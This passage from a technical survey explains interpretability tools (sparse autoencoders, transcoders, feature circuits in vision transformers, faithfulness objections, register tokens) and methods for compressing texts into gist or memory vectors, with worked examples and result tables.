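z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

where E, D and b are learned weights, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. For a vector of 768 numbers, the code might have 12,288 entries with 32 of them active. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖². Each column of D is a direction in the original activations, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly that candidate feature is present. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

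An SAE describes what a layer's vectors contain. A transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda among others introduced in 2024, imitates what a feed-forward block does. It reads the block's input and learns to predict the block's output:

z = TopK(Ex + b)

ŷ = Dz + c

Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where MLP(x) is the block's output and ŷ is the transcoder's. If the two are close enough, an analyst can replace the block with the transcoder.

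### Following a feature backwards

An SAE feature that reads the output of a feed-forward block can be traced back through the block's nonlinear function, usually with a first-order approximation. The derivative of the feature's strength with respect to the block's input is a direction v in the residual stream. The dot product of v with what each earlier part of the network added to the stream approximates that part's contribution to the feature.

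For example, let v be (2, −1). If the token's starting vector contributed (1, 0) and an attention head contributed (0.5, −1), both dot products with v are 2, so the token and its context contribute equally to the feature. The analyst can also trace v back through the head's value and output matrices to find the direction in which a token's vector must point to activate the feature through that head. Comparing this direction with the vocabulary shows which words match it.

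The first worked examples came from small decoder-only language models. In a one-layer model, one feature seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. Tracing it back to the vocabulary showed that an unrelated Hindi character also activated it. Another feature responded to the "'t" in words like "don't". In the linearised block, attention seemed to play no part in this feature, but swapping in attention outputs from other inputs showed that it did. In a two-layer model, the later features were connected to so many earlier ones that the trace was hard to read.

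With transcoders, the analyst doesn't need to linearise the block. A feature adds a multiple of its column of D to the stream, and a feature in a later transcoder takes the dot product of the stream with its row of E. The dot product of that column and row is the strength of the direct connection between the features, which is the same for every input apart from normalisation. If the column is (1, 0.5) and the row is (3, −2), the connection is 2, and a source feature with strength 1.5 adds 3 to the later feature's sum. Routes through attention still depend on the attention weights, which the analyst has to freeze.

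### Training for few connections

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) discourages dense connections during training. The method trains one SAE on a feed-forward block's input and another on its output. The Jacobian from the first code to the second measures how strongly each input feature affects each output feature, and the loss includes the sum of its entries' absolute values. With k active features on each side, at most k² of these derivatives can be nonzero, which makes the calculation practical. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

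In language models, this gave much sparser Jacobians than a pair of ordinary SAEs, with only a small loss in reconstruction and features that were about as easy to interpret. The block was also almost entirely linear between the two sparse codes. This linearity matters because a derivative of zero at one input rules out a connection only if the function is linear.

The researchers also found sparser connections in trained models than in models with random weights, and suggested that the method picks up something real. A reader of their summary pointed out that this comparison is flawed because the number of connections above a fixed threshold depends on their scale. With a threshold of 0.01, a block with connections of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.02 has a count of three. A block that computes the same thing at 0.4 times the scale has connections of 0.2, 0.008 and 0.008, so its count is one, although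 every connection is still there. The researcher who wrote the summary agreed that measuring sparsity is tricky and suggested dividing by a norm that reflects the largest entries.

### Feature circuits in image encoders

An image encoder has hundreds of tokens, so a circuit that tracks every feature at every token becomes unreadable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) simplifies the circuit by averaging each feature over all tokens and skipping the attention and feed-forward blocks. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three encoders: a ViT trained on labels, CLIP and DINOv2. They labelled about 6,600 features by hand.

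In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and included ones for things like the narrow space between two objects. Features in early layers often depended on the patch grid. For example, one detector for L-shaped corners responded only when the corner fell within a single patch.

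To link the features, they estimated how much a feature u affects the score m of the correct class by way of a later feature d:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here u′ is the feature's median value over the dataset. Starting from the last layer, they kept the k features with the most influence on the class, then the k features in the layer before with the most influence on those, and so on. They also pruned and rescaled some of the backward routes because gradients in ViTs are noisy.

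They measured a circuit's faithfulness by holding every feature outside it at its median value. If the class score is 10 for the full network, 2 with every feature at its median and 9 with only the features outside the circuit at their medians, the faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 87.5%. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet pictures.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
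|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons, with the improved method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features, chosen by total influence with raw gradients | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features, with the improved method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Two other tests had more mixed results. Removing the circuit lowered the ViT's score by 99.6%, but removing random features lowered it by 78.1%, so this test barely separates good circuits from bad ones. The researchers also switched off the circuit's features at one layer and measured the activity of its features in later layers. That activity fell by an average of 54.5% in the ViT, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. About half of the activity therefore came through routes outside the circuit.

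The circuits are easy to read. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the three strongest features in each layer were mostly about the colour green up to layer 5. Detectors for round shapes appeared at layer 6 and for round fruit at layer 8. At layer 9, a feature that responded only to Granny Smiths combined the colour green with round fruit. In another circuit, colour-contrast detectors fed line detectors, which fed simple curve detectors, which fed a more complex curve detector. Researchers had earlier found the same sequence in InceptionV1, a convolutional network.

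One circuit also showed that the ViT's "freight car" feature drew on features for containers and wheels but also, mistakenly, on one for graffiti, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them. The researchers found such misleading features in seven classes, using a single picture for each. Removing them raised the model's score for telling real members of a class from pictures with only the misleading feature from 0.854 to 0.904 (where 1 is perfect), while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. A method that analyses a class's entire training set reached 0.917.

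These circuits show which earlier features a later feature depends on, but not how the weights combine them, because the method treats each layer as a single step. Some paths in the circuits also pass through the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that its features don't reconstruct.

### Replacing CLIP's feed-forward blocks

Transcoders come closer to the weights. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained a version in which each block's output can draw on sparse codes from its own layer and all earlier ones:

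ŷⱼ = Σ zᵢ Dᵢⱼ, summed over layers i ≤ j

In CLIP's ViT-B/32, a transformer with 12 layers and 32-pixel patches, these reconstructions captured about 90% of the variance in the blocks' outputs. On one image collection, the best version captured at least 96% in the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9.

They then ran CLIP with the reconstructions in place of the blocks and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes. Replacing the last five blocks for all tokens left accuracy unchanged at 80.4%, but replacing all twelve lowered it to 68.9%, because errors built up from layer to layer. Ordinary transcoders, which use only their own layer's code, did slightly better at 70.1%. For the version of CLIP with 16-pixel patches, accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 83.1% with the best choice of threshold.

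When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all twelve blocks only for the class token, accuracy stayed at 80.9%. This is an easy test because the patches still passed through the original blocks, and Gandelsman and colleagues had already found that CLIP's accuracy depends little on what these blocks add directly.

The sum over layers also shows how much each layer contributes to a reconstruction. For patches, most of the contribution came from the block's own layer, while for the class token it was spread over many layers. In the last block, removing the layer that contributed most lowered ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four layers that contributed most preserved accuracy.

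A cross-layer transcoder can skip steps in the computation, though. Suppose block 3 uses a feature that block 2 computed from information in layer 1. The transcoder can predict block 3's output directly from layer 1, omitting block 2. A large attribution to an early layer may therefore mean only that the information started there.

### Abstract concepts and written words

A picture can't show anger directly, but it can show a red face and flames. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, asked whether image encoders recognise abstract concepts through concrete ones. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words and trained transcoders on CLIP and DINOv2. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

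A(s → t) = aₛ · ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

where aₛ and aₜ are the features' activations. Starting with a credit of 1 at the output, each feature divides its credit among the earlier features that support it. If two features support a third with strengths of 3 and 1, they get 75% and 25% of its credit.

In CLIP, features for colours and simple shapes received most of the attribution in every layer, but the share for objects, abstract concepts and text grew with depth. CLIP processed icons that consisted mainly of a written word through a separate path. For an icon of the word "bang", one path led from "black" and "stroke" through "cartoon" and "bright" to "font". This switch to text was much less clear in DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions.

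Ding and colleagues tested the paths by adding noise to the contributions of the features in them. At one noise level, adding noise to features that held half the credit lowered the probability of the correct word by a factor of about seven, while adding it to random features had almost no effect. Human judges found a specific relation between the concrete and the abstract concept in 74.6% of strong links, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs. They classed 45.6% of the strong links as metonymy, in which one thing stands for another related to it.

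The labels on the paths call for some caution because the labeling method makes every path look relevant to its picture. A language model listed the concepts visible in each icon, and a feature could receive only labels from that list. The transcoders are also not very sparse, since they keep 1,024 features active at a time to describe vectors of only 768 numbers.

Because CLIP can read text in images, it may classify a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" is written over it. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible. They trained a transcoder with a separate encoder for each head and a shared decoder that predicts the attention block's output, so that every feature belongs to one head.

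The researchers scored the heads in two ways. The clarity score is the average similarity between the CLIP codes of the pictures that activate a feature. It is high for a feature that responds to Siamese cats and low for one that responds to unrelated pictures with similar lettering. The text attribution score measures how much of a feature's activation depends on patches where the researchers had inserted text. In the late layers, heads with low clarity tended to have high text attribution, although the two scores use different information.

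In the selected heads, they then moved all the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself. The table shows accuracy at naming the object, averaged over five sizes of CLIP. Dyslexify is an earlier method that picks heads by their attention weights and needs labelled pictures.

| Heads suppressed | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 (added text) | Disentangling (added text) | PAINT (added text) |
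|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Chosen by Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large reduced the loss on ordinary pictures to 0.2 or 0.3 points and kept most of the gain. Because Liu and colleagues changed the attention of CLIP itself, the gains are evidence about the real network, even if the transcoder describes the heads imperfectly. The gains show that these heads carry information about written words to the class token, but not how the heads recognise letters.

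### What the sparse autoencoder's encoder can't do

All these tools have small encoders of their own, usually one linear layer followed by a threshold. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) proved that such an encoder can't always find the right sparse code, even when that code is unique.

The earlier example of superposition, with three arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart in a plane, is enough to show the problem. The arrows d₁, d₂ and d₃ add up to zero and divide the plane into three sectors. Suppose at most two features are active at once, with positive strengths. Any point inside a sector can be made by mixing the two arrows at its edges in exactly one way, so a correct code always exists.

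Suppose an encoder computes the first feature's strength as max(0, w · x + c). It must return 1 for d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, because the first feature has strength 1 in all three. Adding d₂ or d₃ to d₁ therefore can't change w · x + c, so w · d₂ and w · d₃ are both zero. Since d₁ = −d₂ − d₃, w · d₁ is also zero, so c must be 1. But then the encoder also returns 1 for d₂ alone, where the first feature is absent. Keeping the two largest values instead of using a threshold doesn't help, because the same equations still make w zero.

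O'Neill and Klindt extend this to any number of features greater than the number of dimensions, provided at least two can be active together and the sparse code is recoverable in principle. They call the shortfall an amortisation gap. The encoder saves compute by applying one function to every input, whereas sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each.

The theorem proves that the gap exists but not that it is large. In simulations with 16 features in eight dimensions and three active at a time, sparse coding recovered the true strengths over 10% better than an SAE. On activations from GPT-2, a decoder-only model, an SAE whose encoder had an extra hidden layer had a relative error of 0.051, compared with 0.062 for an ordinary SAE. Both had about 40 active features, and their features were about equally easy to interpret.

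Some researchers prefer the weak encoder because the network's next layer also begins with a linear map, so the network may not use a feature that only a complicated search can find. O'Neill and Klindt consider this too cautious, because a transformer produces its activations through many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation.

### Encoding one feature at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, propose a stronger encoder called MP-SAE, based on an older algorithm known as matching pursuit. It works in steps:

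1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to explain.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every feature direction and pick the largest.
3. Add that amount to the feature's strength and subtract the feature's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

In the three-feature example, suppose the first feature has strength 1 and the second 0.5. The dot products with the three directions are 0.75, 0 and −0.75, so an encoder that uses them directly misses the second feature. Matching pursuit starts by giving the first feature a strength of 0.75. After it subtracts that contribution from the input, the remainder has a dot product of 0.375 with the second direction, so the second feature can now be detected. After four steps the strengths are 0.94 and 0.47, and with further steps they converge to 1 and 0.5.

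On the final layers of CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than other SAEs with the same number of active features. Running MP-SAE for more steps never increases its error, while an SAE trained with TopK can get worse when k is changed. In CLIP's shared space for pictures and captions, MP-SAE found many features that responded to both, while ordinary SAEs mostly found features that responded to only one.

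MP-SAE suits features arranged in a hierarchy, but Costa and colleagues don't present it as a better architecture in general. Its greedy choices can be wrong when features are strongly entangled. It also makes tracing harder, because a feature's strength also depends on which features were chosen before it. An ordinary SAE computes each feature's initial sum with one dot product, which an analyst can split among earlier parts of the network.

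A code can even consist of ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The activations came from Anthropic's Claude models, not from encoders. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variance. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely reduced this figure, so the text seems to contain little hidden code. But the descriptions often include invented details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in a passage about his dynasty. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several tokens. The writing also gets worse during training. And a description of what an activation contains doesn't explain which weights produced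 it.

### Same outputs, different mechanism

The most serious objection to transcoders is that they can match a block's outputs while computing them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example, in which the block outputs the absolute value of each coordinate of its input separately. A transcoder normally learns this correctly, with one feature for positive and one for negative values of each coordinate. But when Olah made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that detects p and outputs all of it at once, although the block treats p like any other input.

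The penalty on active features causes this, because it is smaller for one special feature than for three general ones. A simplified version of the special feature outputs p multiplied by max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). At p, the max term equals 1, so the output is correct. If the first input drops to 0.5, the block's first three outputs are 0.5, 1 and 1, but the special feature gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A circuit traced through this feature would wrongly show each output depending on all three inputs.

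The error is visible in the Jacobian at p. In the block's Jacobian, each input affects only its own output, while in the transcoder's, every input affects all three outputs. Olah therefore added the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss, which removed the special feature in this example. This may not work as well elsewhere, because a transcoder can produce the right derivatives with large weights on features that are barely active, and superposition probably blurs the real Jacobian. Olah describes the note as very preliminary. He also points out that a transcoder can't stray too far from the network's computation, because it has to match the network after every layer.

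This objection applies to some of the vision results more than others. It applies fully to the cross-layer transcoders, because accuracy and explained variance only compare outputs and so can't rule out a feature like Olah's. The residual replacement model takes its derivatives through the ViT's own layers, although it prunes and rescales them. Removing the graffiti feature and suppressing the text heads both changed the behaviour of the original networks, so those findings don't depend on a replacement model computing things the same way as the original.

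Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use formal methods to raise a related objection, and they study only language models. They first checked whether the 20 strongest features stay the same after a paraphrase. In GPT-2's SAEs, replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 of the 20 in place, averaged over layers, and rewording the whole sentence left about five. GPT-2's transcoders kept more of them, about 18 after the synonym replacement and 14 after the rewording.

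They then defined a stand-in as δ-equivalent to a block if their outputs differ by at most δ in every coordinate, for every activation in a region around an input. In the absolute-value example, a region that includes (0.5, 1, 1, 0, …) would reveal the special feature, because two outputs there are wrong by 0.5. Software for verifying neural networks can prove an upper limit for δ, and a search for activations with large errors gives a lower limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers and were generally higher for transcoders than for SAEs. However, the regions may contain activations that no real sentence produces, so the largest error may never occur in use.

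Training an SAE on such regions cut the proven limit in one GPT-2 layer by about 90% and left fewer features active. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features when the wording changed. They attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself, because the model's own computation often changes along with the features. GPT-2 predicted a different next token for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word.

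## How is a whole text or image squeezed into a few vectors?

Features and circuits describe what an encoder does at each token, but many uses need far fewer vectors than tokens. A search engine compares documents using one vector each, and a language model runs faster if it reads a long report as fifty vectors instead of five thousand. Engineers usually produce these vectors by averaging the token vectors, using the vector of a special summary token, or training extra tokens to hold the content.

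### What an average keeps

For token vectors x₁ to x_T, averaging (mean pooling) gives

s = (1/T) Σₜ xₜ

Averaging is linear, so position t contributes exactly xₜ/T, without the frozen scales needed to split a vector through the encoder's layers. The dot product of two averaged texts is also exactly a sum of terms, one for each pair of tokens. A linear probe on s returns the average of the scores it would give the separate tokens, so it can't distinguish texts whose scores have the same average. For example, it gives a ten-token sentence the same score whether a property has strength 0.3 at every token or strength 3 at one token and 0 at the rest.

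Averaging token vectors ignores their order. If "dog", "bites" and "man" have the vectors d, b and m, then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both average to (d + b + m)/3. The averages can differ only if earlier layers have made the token vectors depend on word order.

The layers have to combine each word with its role, because just adding a role label to each word's vector doesn't distinguish the two sentences. With a subject label u and an object label v, the first sentence sums to (d + u) + b + (m + v) and the second to (m + u) + b + (d + v), which is the same total. The position patterns that a transformer adds at the start also contribute the same total to both sentences. An attention head can combine word and role by attending from the verb to its subject and multiplying the subject's vector by a matrix M. It then adds Md to "bites" in one sentence and Mm in the other, so the two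 averages differ as long as Md and Mm do.

### Taking a pooled sentence apart

Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, used the linearity of averaging to describe sentence vectors in terms of features. As in a sparse autoencoder, they approximated each token vector as Dzₜ, but they also trained the codes zₜ to predict each word's part of speech and grammatical role. They call the columns of D atoms. The pooled vector is then roughly Dz̄, where z̄ is the average code, and atom k contributes

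aₖ = z̄ₖ⟨dₖ, s⟩

If the dictionary is exact, these contributions add up to the squared length of s. Suppose the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have average strengths of 2 and 1. Then s is (2.6, 0.8), the contributions are 5.2 and 2.2, and the first atom accounts for 70% of the total.

Linear probes on the tokens of three sentence encoders, taken before pooling, identified parts of speech with up to 89% accuracy, compared with 94% for a nonlinear probe on the same encoder. An SVD of the probe weights gave some directions that matched a single label, such as one for interjections. Tehenan and colleagues take this as a sign that different properties occupy separate linear subspaces. Some atoms of the learned dictionary were similarly specialised. Adjectives that modify a noun, such as "technical" and "major", accounted for 92% of one atom's activity. However, the labels helped to train the dictionary,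 so the training itself produced some of the agreement between atoms and labels.

In a study of pooling in one small encoder, MiniLM, with 64 atoms, nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the pooled vectors. Among grammatical roles, subjects, objects and the root of the sentence (usually the main verb) contributed most. Numerals and punctuation contributed little.

This ranking partly reflects how common each kind of word is, because an atom that is active more often has a higher average strength. A property can also survive pooling even if its contribution is small. For example, a numeral may add little to the length of s but still be easy to recover from s if few other words use its direction. A probe on the pooled vectors would test this directly, and pairs like the two dog sentences would test word order.

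### Summary tokens and registers

A summary token replaces the equal weights of an average with attention weights that depend on the input. If a picture of a dog is split into 256 patches, averaging gives each patch a weight of 1/256, while a summary token can put most of its weight on the patches showing the dog and almost none on the sky. People often plot these weights over the picture to show which parts the encoder attended to.

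In 2023, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced strange bright spots in such maps to a few tokens with very long vectors (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*). In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of the patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens became distinct around layer 15 of 40 and appeared mostly on plain background patches that resembled their neighbours.

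Probes recovered less local information from these tokens than from normal ones, but more about the whole image. A linear probe identified a token's position with 22.8% accuracy from the long vectors and 41.7% from normal ones. With a single long vector, a probe could identify an aircraft model 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a normal one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder reuses redundant patches to store global information.

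They therefore trained encoders with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and whose outputs later parts of the system don't use. The long patch vectors disappeared. DINOv2's score for finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one collection, though OpenCLIP's fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. These gains show that registers are useful but reveal little about how the long vectors arise.

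The original study found long vectors only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work and also found them in small models of other families, such as DeiT3-S. In DINOv2-L, some bright spots in the attention maps fell on tokens with vectors of ordinary length, so a bright spot doesn't prove that a token's vector is long.

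### The neurons behind the long vectors

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the cause of the long vectors in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, where they first appeared after the feed-forward block of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that block were consistently very active at the positions of these vectors. Those neurons were active at all such positions, regardless of where they were in the image.

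To test whether such neurons create the long vectors, the researchers selected ten from the layers up to that point. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector moved to the chosen patch, and so did the summary token's attention. The method also worked with several patches at once, including a set arranged in the shape of a heart. Changing random neurons had little effect. This is direct evidence that the selected neurons control where the long vectors form, but it doesn't explain why those neurons respond to plain background.

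The same edit can move the long vectors from the image patches to an extra token that starts as all zeros. OpenCLIP's accuracy stayed at 71.3% after this change, with no retraining. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons altogether, accuracy dropped by about 20%. The encoder therefore needs these activations, but they don't have to be in the patch tokens.

### Does the content of a register matter?

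Registers may not hold facts about the picture that the encoder later retrieves. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) tested whether they do in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* by replacing the registers after every block and measuring how well a linear classifier did on ImageNet pictures.

| Registers replaced by | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
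| Nothing (unchanged) | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Their average over many pictures | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers from other pictures | 67.8% | 62.0% |

Replacing the values in the registers did damage only when the replacements were zeros. Parodi and colleagues conclude that these encoders need plausible values in the registers, but not values specific to the picture. Zeros are unlike anything the later layers received in training, so the damage spreads from layer to layer. The finding also held for matching image parts and outlining objects. Replacing the summary token with its average inevitably reduced classification to chance, because the classifier then received the same vector for every picture.

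These were small and medium-sized models, and the larger ones seem to work differently. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, split what the summary token receives in the last attention layer into a part from the patches and a part from the registers, then removed one part at a time. In the two smaller DINOv2 models, the patches alone arranged pictures almost as the full output did. In the largest, the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches alone. For one picture, the part from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the whole, so a clean-looking attention map over the patches showed almost nothing about the final vector.

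Lappe and Giese also explain why registers can look the same for every picture. In the largest model, the longest register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between pictures, but a few huge coordinates can produce such a figure on their own. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998 although their second coordinates are opposite. Layer normalisation shrinks the huge coordinates before attention, so the weights can then use the small ones.

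Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) interpret the long vectors differently. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, they trained sparse autoencoders on layer 8 of DINOv2-small and say the longest patch tokens carry texture, while register features corresponded to objects and other high-level content. However, Darcet and colleagues saw no outliers in a DINOv2 model of this size, so the tokens Varma and colleagues selected, the longest 2.37%, may be ordinary background patches.

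Their ablations are also hard to interpret. Removing the five most active register features changed the output's cosine similarity by 48%, but removing the five least active ones changed it by 47%, so the damage can't depend much on what the features represent. They report that averaging out two of the four registers was enough to cause this damage, but Parodi and colleagues averaged out all four in a model of the same size and still measured a similarity of 0.96.

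### Forcing a text through gist tokens

For long texts, researchers often use a language model as the compressor. Most of these models are decoder-only, but here they serve as encoders, turning a document into vectors for a later pass to read. Mu and colleagues introduced gist tokens for this in 2023. The model reads the text, then a few gist tokens, then the question. A mask blocks attention from the question and answer to the text, so the text can affect the answer only through the gist tokens. The system can then delete the text and keep only the gist tokens' stored keys and values.

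In *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025) found that gisting works for instructions of about 20 tokens, even when they are compressed to a tenth of their length, but not for documents of a few hundred tokens or more. It failed even when there were as many gist tokens as text tokens and the model only had to copy the text. Averaging each group of neighbouring vectors, without a trained compressor, roughly halved the errors on three of their datasets.

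One of the three obstacles they identified is a delay. Normally, the question's tokens in layer 5 attend to layer 4's representations of the text. With gist tokens, layer 5 must first gather that content into the gist tokens, so the question's tokens can't use it until layer 6. Storing the gist vectors one layer lower removes the delay, but on its own this change improved results only marginally and sometimes made them slightly worse.

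Next, they gave the compression step its own trained weights, so that the same weights no longer had to both copy text and answer questions. This helped on most datasets, but copying was still imperfect. Finally, they spread the gist tokens through the text and let each one attend only to a nearby stretch. The combined method, GistPool, copied almost perfectly. The table shows the share of answers from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that another language model judged wrong.

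| Method | FairytaleQA | RACE | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 18.2% | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| Gist tokens, half the length | 70.6% | 33.5% | 60.6% |
| Averaging, half the length | 36.8% | 12.6% | 29.6% |
| GistPool, half the length | 40.2% | 10.8% | 16.6% |
| Gist tokens, a tenth | 72.8% | 29.0% | 57.2% |
| Averaging, a tenth | 57.6% | 18.0% | 41.6% |
| GistPool, a tenth | 38.2% | 8.2% | 22.4% |
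| No text | 71.8% | 24.8% | 65.6% |

Ordinary gist tokens did hardly better than no text, and on RACE they did worse. On two datasets, GistPool did better when the text was compressed to a tenth of its length than to half, so differences of two or three points probably mean little.

A separate experiment shows why the restricted mask helps. Petrov and colleagues trained a single transformer layer to output the average of each group of input vectors. The layer succeeded almost perfectly with the restricted mask, but with an ordinary mask it could learn the task for real word vectors only if every text had the same length.

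They also proved that attention with bounded weights can't copy or average selectively in arbitrarily long texts, because the softmax gives every token some of the attention. If one token scores 5 and all the others score 0, that token gets 54% of the attention among 128 tokens but only 3.5% among 4,096. A mask that admits only a short stretch of text limits how many tokens share the attention.

### Overlap and the last layer

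*Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds two more causes. The first is that each gist token computes its attention weights independently, so several can gather information from the same passage while other passages go uncovered. In ICAE, an earlier compressor, the gist tokens' attention patterns were highly correlated. The second cause is that most compressors pass on only the last layer's vectors. When Ye and colleagues trained a small compressor on each layer separately, the last layer gave the worst answers, which is consistent with what Skean and colleagues found for text classification.

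Their own method, ComprExIT, leaves the language model frozen and takes a weighted mixture of all its layers at each token. It then distributes the tokens' content among the output vectors under a shared budget, so that every output vector receives the same total amount. They measured F1, the overlap in words between the given and the correct answer, on six question-answering datasets with texts of up to 512 tokens. With Llama 3.2 1B, the averages were:

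| | A quarter of the length | An eighth | A sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAE | 56.2 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| ComprExIT | 66.6 | 58.7 | 52.5 |

With the full text, the same model scored 66.7 after light tuning. ComprExIT scored about the same at a quarter of the length, but it did worse on some datasets. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from the text, it scored 68.1 against 81.1 for the full text. It made up for this on datasets such as SearchQA, where it beat the full text by eight points, probably because it learned more about the task in training.

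Removing parts of the method gives better evidence about causes. Removing the shared budget lowered average F1 from 66.6 to 61.9, and using only the last layer lowered it to 49.4. The second drop may be larger than in other compressors because the frozen model's last layer was still specialised for predicting the next word.

Better answers could also mean that the vectors are easier for the language model to use, even if they don't contain more of the text. To test this, Ye and colleagues trained a new decoder from scratch to rebuild the text from each method's vectors, this time with Llama 3.2 3B. Its average loss per token was 4.29 with ICAE, equivalent to guessing among 73 equally likely tokens, and 0.64 with ComprExIT, equivalent to guessing among about two. ComprExIT's vectors therefore keep more of the text in recoverable form.

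### Content that is kept but not used

A language model can sometimes reproduce a text from its compressed vectors but fail to use it well for other tasks. Pilchen, Grave and Perez (2025), in *ARC-Encoder*, trained an encoder without a causal mask to feed a frozen language model. The encoder could compress short passages to a sixteenth of their length, and the language model could then reproduce them almost perfectly. But on other tasks the model tended to recite the passage instead of picking out the information needed to answer the question. Training only on reconstruction gave an average score of 37.5, while using 20% of the training batches for reconstruction and the rest for continuing the text gave 41.6.

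ARC-Encoder pools by averaging the queries of neighbouring tokens in its last attention layer, while the keys and values stay separate. With Llama 3.1 8B as the decoder, the average score over question answering, translation and summarisation was 48.0 at a quarter of the original length and 45.0 at an eighth, compared with 47.4 for the full text. With Mistral 7B, the scores were 46.5 and 43.4, compared with 49.2. Pooling to an eighth scored 41.7 overall, against 38.4 for learned memory tokens, which work much like gist tokens. Memory tokens did better at translating sentences of about 30 tokens, which needed little compression.

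Learned tokens can also become redundant. In *Learning to Compress*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 to condense a text into eight memory tokens and averaged these into one vector for search and classification. The memory tokens became very similar to one another, and the averaged vectors varied along only about 10 to 100 of their 4,096 dimensions, depending on the training goal. Training on reconstruction gave an average score of 35.8 across 14 tasks, barely above the 33.1 from the untrained model's last token. Training the model to predict a continuation as if it had seen the whole text gave 52.5.

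There is also a limit that no design can avoid. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply a standard result from information theory to any compressed memory of B bits. If the answer is one of N possibilities and has an entropy of H bits once the question is known, the chance of error is at least

(H − B − 1) / log₂ N

With 1,024 equally likely answers, H is 10, so a 4-bit memory leads to errors at least half the time. Current compressors have more raw storage than this limit requires. Pilchen and colleagues cite a result by Kuratov and colleagues in which a single vector of 4,096 numbers held a passage of about 1,568 tokens. At 17 bits per token, the passage takes at most 27,000 bits, while 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits.

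Compressing a text before the question is known takes more bits, because the memory has to serve every question that might come. Colaco and Lahjouji put the extra bits at roughly the entropy of the question, but the number can be far higher. If a text states 100 unrelated facts of 10 bits each, a compressor needs 10 bits if it knows which fact the question is about and all 1,000 if it doesn't. The difference is 990 bits, while the entropy of the choice of question is less than 7 bits.
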